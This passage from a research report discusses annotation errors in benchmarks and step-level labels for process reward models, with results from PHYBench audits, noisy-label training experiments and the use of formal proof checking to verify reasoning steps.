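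When researchers check disputed items in detail, they sometimes find that the benchmark was at fault rather than the model. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 100 questions from PHYBench, a collection of school and olympiad physics problems. The model GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each question, and the benchmark still marked its answers to 56 of them wrong. The auditors blamed the model for only three of these. They attributed 13 to faulty questions or answers in the benchmark, and 40 to grading software that had rejected correct answers. After they removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading, the model's average score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

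Such mistakes can affect any benchmark that scores final answers automatically, including *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts agree far less on steps than on final answers, so step labels are likely to have more mistakes, and those mistakes matter more as checkers improve. Under the q² model, if a checker is right 90% of the time and an annotator 66% of the time, the checker is right in about three quarters of the cases where they differ, so researchers would be wrong to count all of these cases as the checker's failures.

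A model can still be a useful second annotator if researchers check its labels before accepting them. A person can read the step the model named and decide whether the objection holds, which is usually quicker than searching the whole trace. To learn how accurate the original labels were, the person should also check some traces on which the original annotator and the model agreed.

### Training on imperfect labels

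Misplacing the first error makes only some of a trace's step labels wrong. Suppose an annotator with a q of 0.66 labels ten-step traces and is typically three steps off when wrong. If all the step labels are derived from the annotator's choice of first error, about 10% of them will be wrong. Training can often work despite that much random noise, because the model learns from the average over many examples. But these wrong labels all lie close to the first error, where accurate examples matter most for training a checker.

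Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tested a related kind of noise. They trained a process reward model on 30,000 traces from PRM800K, half of which contained an error. The labels indicated only whether a trace had an error, not where it was. They then replaced 5% to 20% of the correct traces with faulty ones still labelled as correct, which imitates an annotator overlooking an error. They evaluated the model on ProcessBench using F1, which combines accuracy at identifying the exact step of the error in faulty solutions with accuracy on clean ones.

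| Correct traces replaced by faulty ones | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

The loss was small. It also didn't grow steadily, so some of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. The highest noise level was 20% of the correct half, which is only 10% of all the labels. The experiment covers only missed errors, not false objections to sound traces or labels that put an error at the wrong step.

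Jia and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone worked nearly as well as training on the location of the first error. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, F1 was 46.0 with verdicts and 49.5 with step labels. This is encouraging because experts agree more on whether a trace contains an error than on where it is. However, the verdicts in both experiments came from step labels, so someone had already checked the steps for errors. Verdicts based only on the final answer are easier to collect, but they would count a trace with a faulty step as correct whenever its final answer was right.

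Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of labelling steps without people. A language model continues the solution from a given step eight times, and the step is labelled "correct" if any continuation reaches the right answer. A wrong step can therefore be labelled "correct" if the model repairs the mistake later. In their test, these labels matched human labels on only 66.5% of steps.

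A process reward model trained on such labels had an average F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench. A language model was then used to find continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step in question, and these no longer counted as successes. Agreement with human labels rose only to 69.3%, but F1 rose to 44.3. Also revising labels during training when they strongly conflicted with the process reward model's predictions raised F1 to 57.4.

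The F1 scores from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and data and the automatic labels contained far more mistakes. But Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A checker can average out occasional oversights, but it will learn a habit that most annotators share. If annotators regularly accept a claim because the solver calls it "well known", the checker will probably learn to accept such claims too.

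Neither experiment used human labels that misplaced the first error. Researchers could test the effect of such labels by taking traces with reliable labels, moving some of the labels at random, and moving others toward the steps that annotators most often choose by mistake. Comparing the two would show how much of the harm from misplaced labels comes from annotators tending to make the same mistakes.

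### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant avoids many of these problems because it applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof is. Grayzel says these programs give trustworthy guarantees, but expects people and language models to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover the full range of research mathematics. That coverage is growing quickly, as the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups showed.

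To label an informal solution this way, someone first has to translate each step into a formal statement. A program can then try both to prove the statement from the earlier steps and to disprove it, and any proof or disproof it finds holds regardless of annotators' opinions. In the trace about n² + 45, it would easily disprove the claims that 45 has only two factorizations and that 22 + 6 is 26. It would also show that n = 2 is a solution the solver left out.

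The program would also prove that n must be even, although the solver gave no reason for it. The annotation rule would still determine whether that omission is an error and whether to count the false claim in step 4, which the solver withdraws in the next line. Formal checking can establish which statements are true, so it would remove the disagreements that arise because an annotator overlooked a mistake. Annotators would still have to decide how much justification a solution needs.

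Translation can introduce new mistakes. A solver may write "the function is smooth" and mean that it has one continuous derivative, while the translator writes that it has infinitely many. The program might then reject a sound step or accept a faulty one, and its result would look certain. Someone who understands the original text has to compare it with the translation, and experts can disagree about what an unclear sentence means. If the program can neither prove nor disprove a step, the label remains undecided.

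Outside mathematics, a proof assistant can check less of the argument. In the travel-planning run, it could confirm that two nights at $317 cost $634, but not that the listed price was for one night. In physics, it can check a derivation from stated equations, but not whether those equations describe the object in question. Some of these questions can be tested in other ways, such as by running the code or repeating a measurement. Whether a planner should have asked for more information before booking remains a matter of judgment.

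Researchers could also use formal checking to measure annotators' accuracy directly, instead of inferring q from agreement. They could take solutions whose steps a proof assistant has already checked, have experts mark the first false statement, and count how often the experts are right. With 200 such traces, they could estimate an accuracy of about 66% to within 7 percentage points. They could also see whether wrong choices cluster on the same steps, which agreement figures alone can't show. The result would apply to the kind of mathematics tested, but might not carry over to proofs in other fields or to agent logs.
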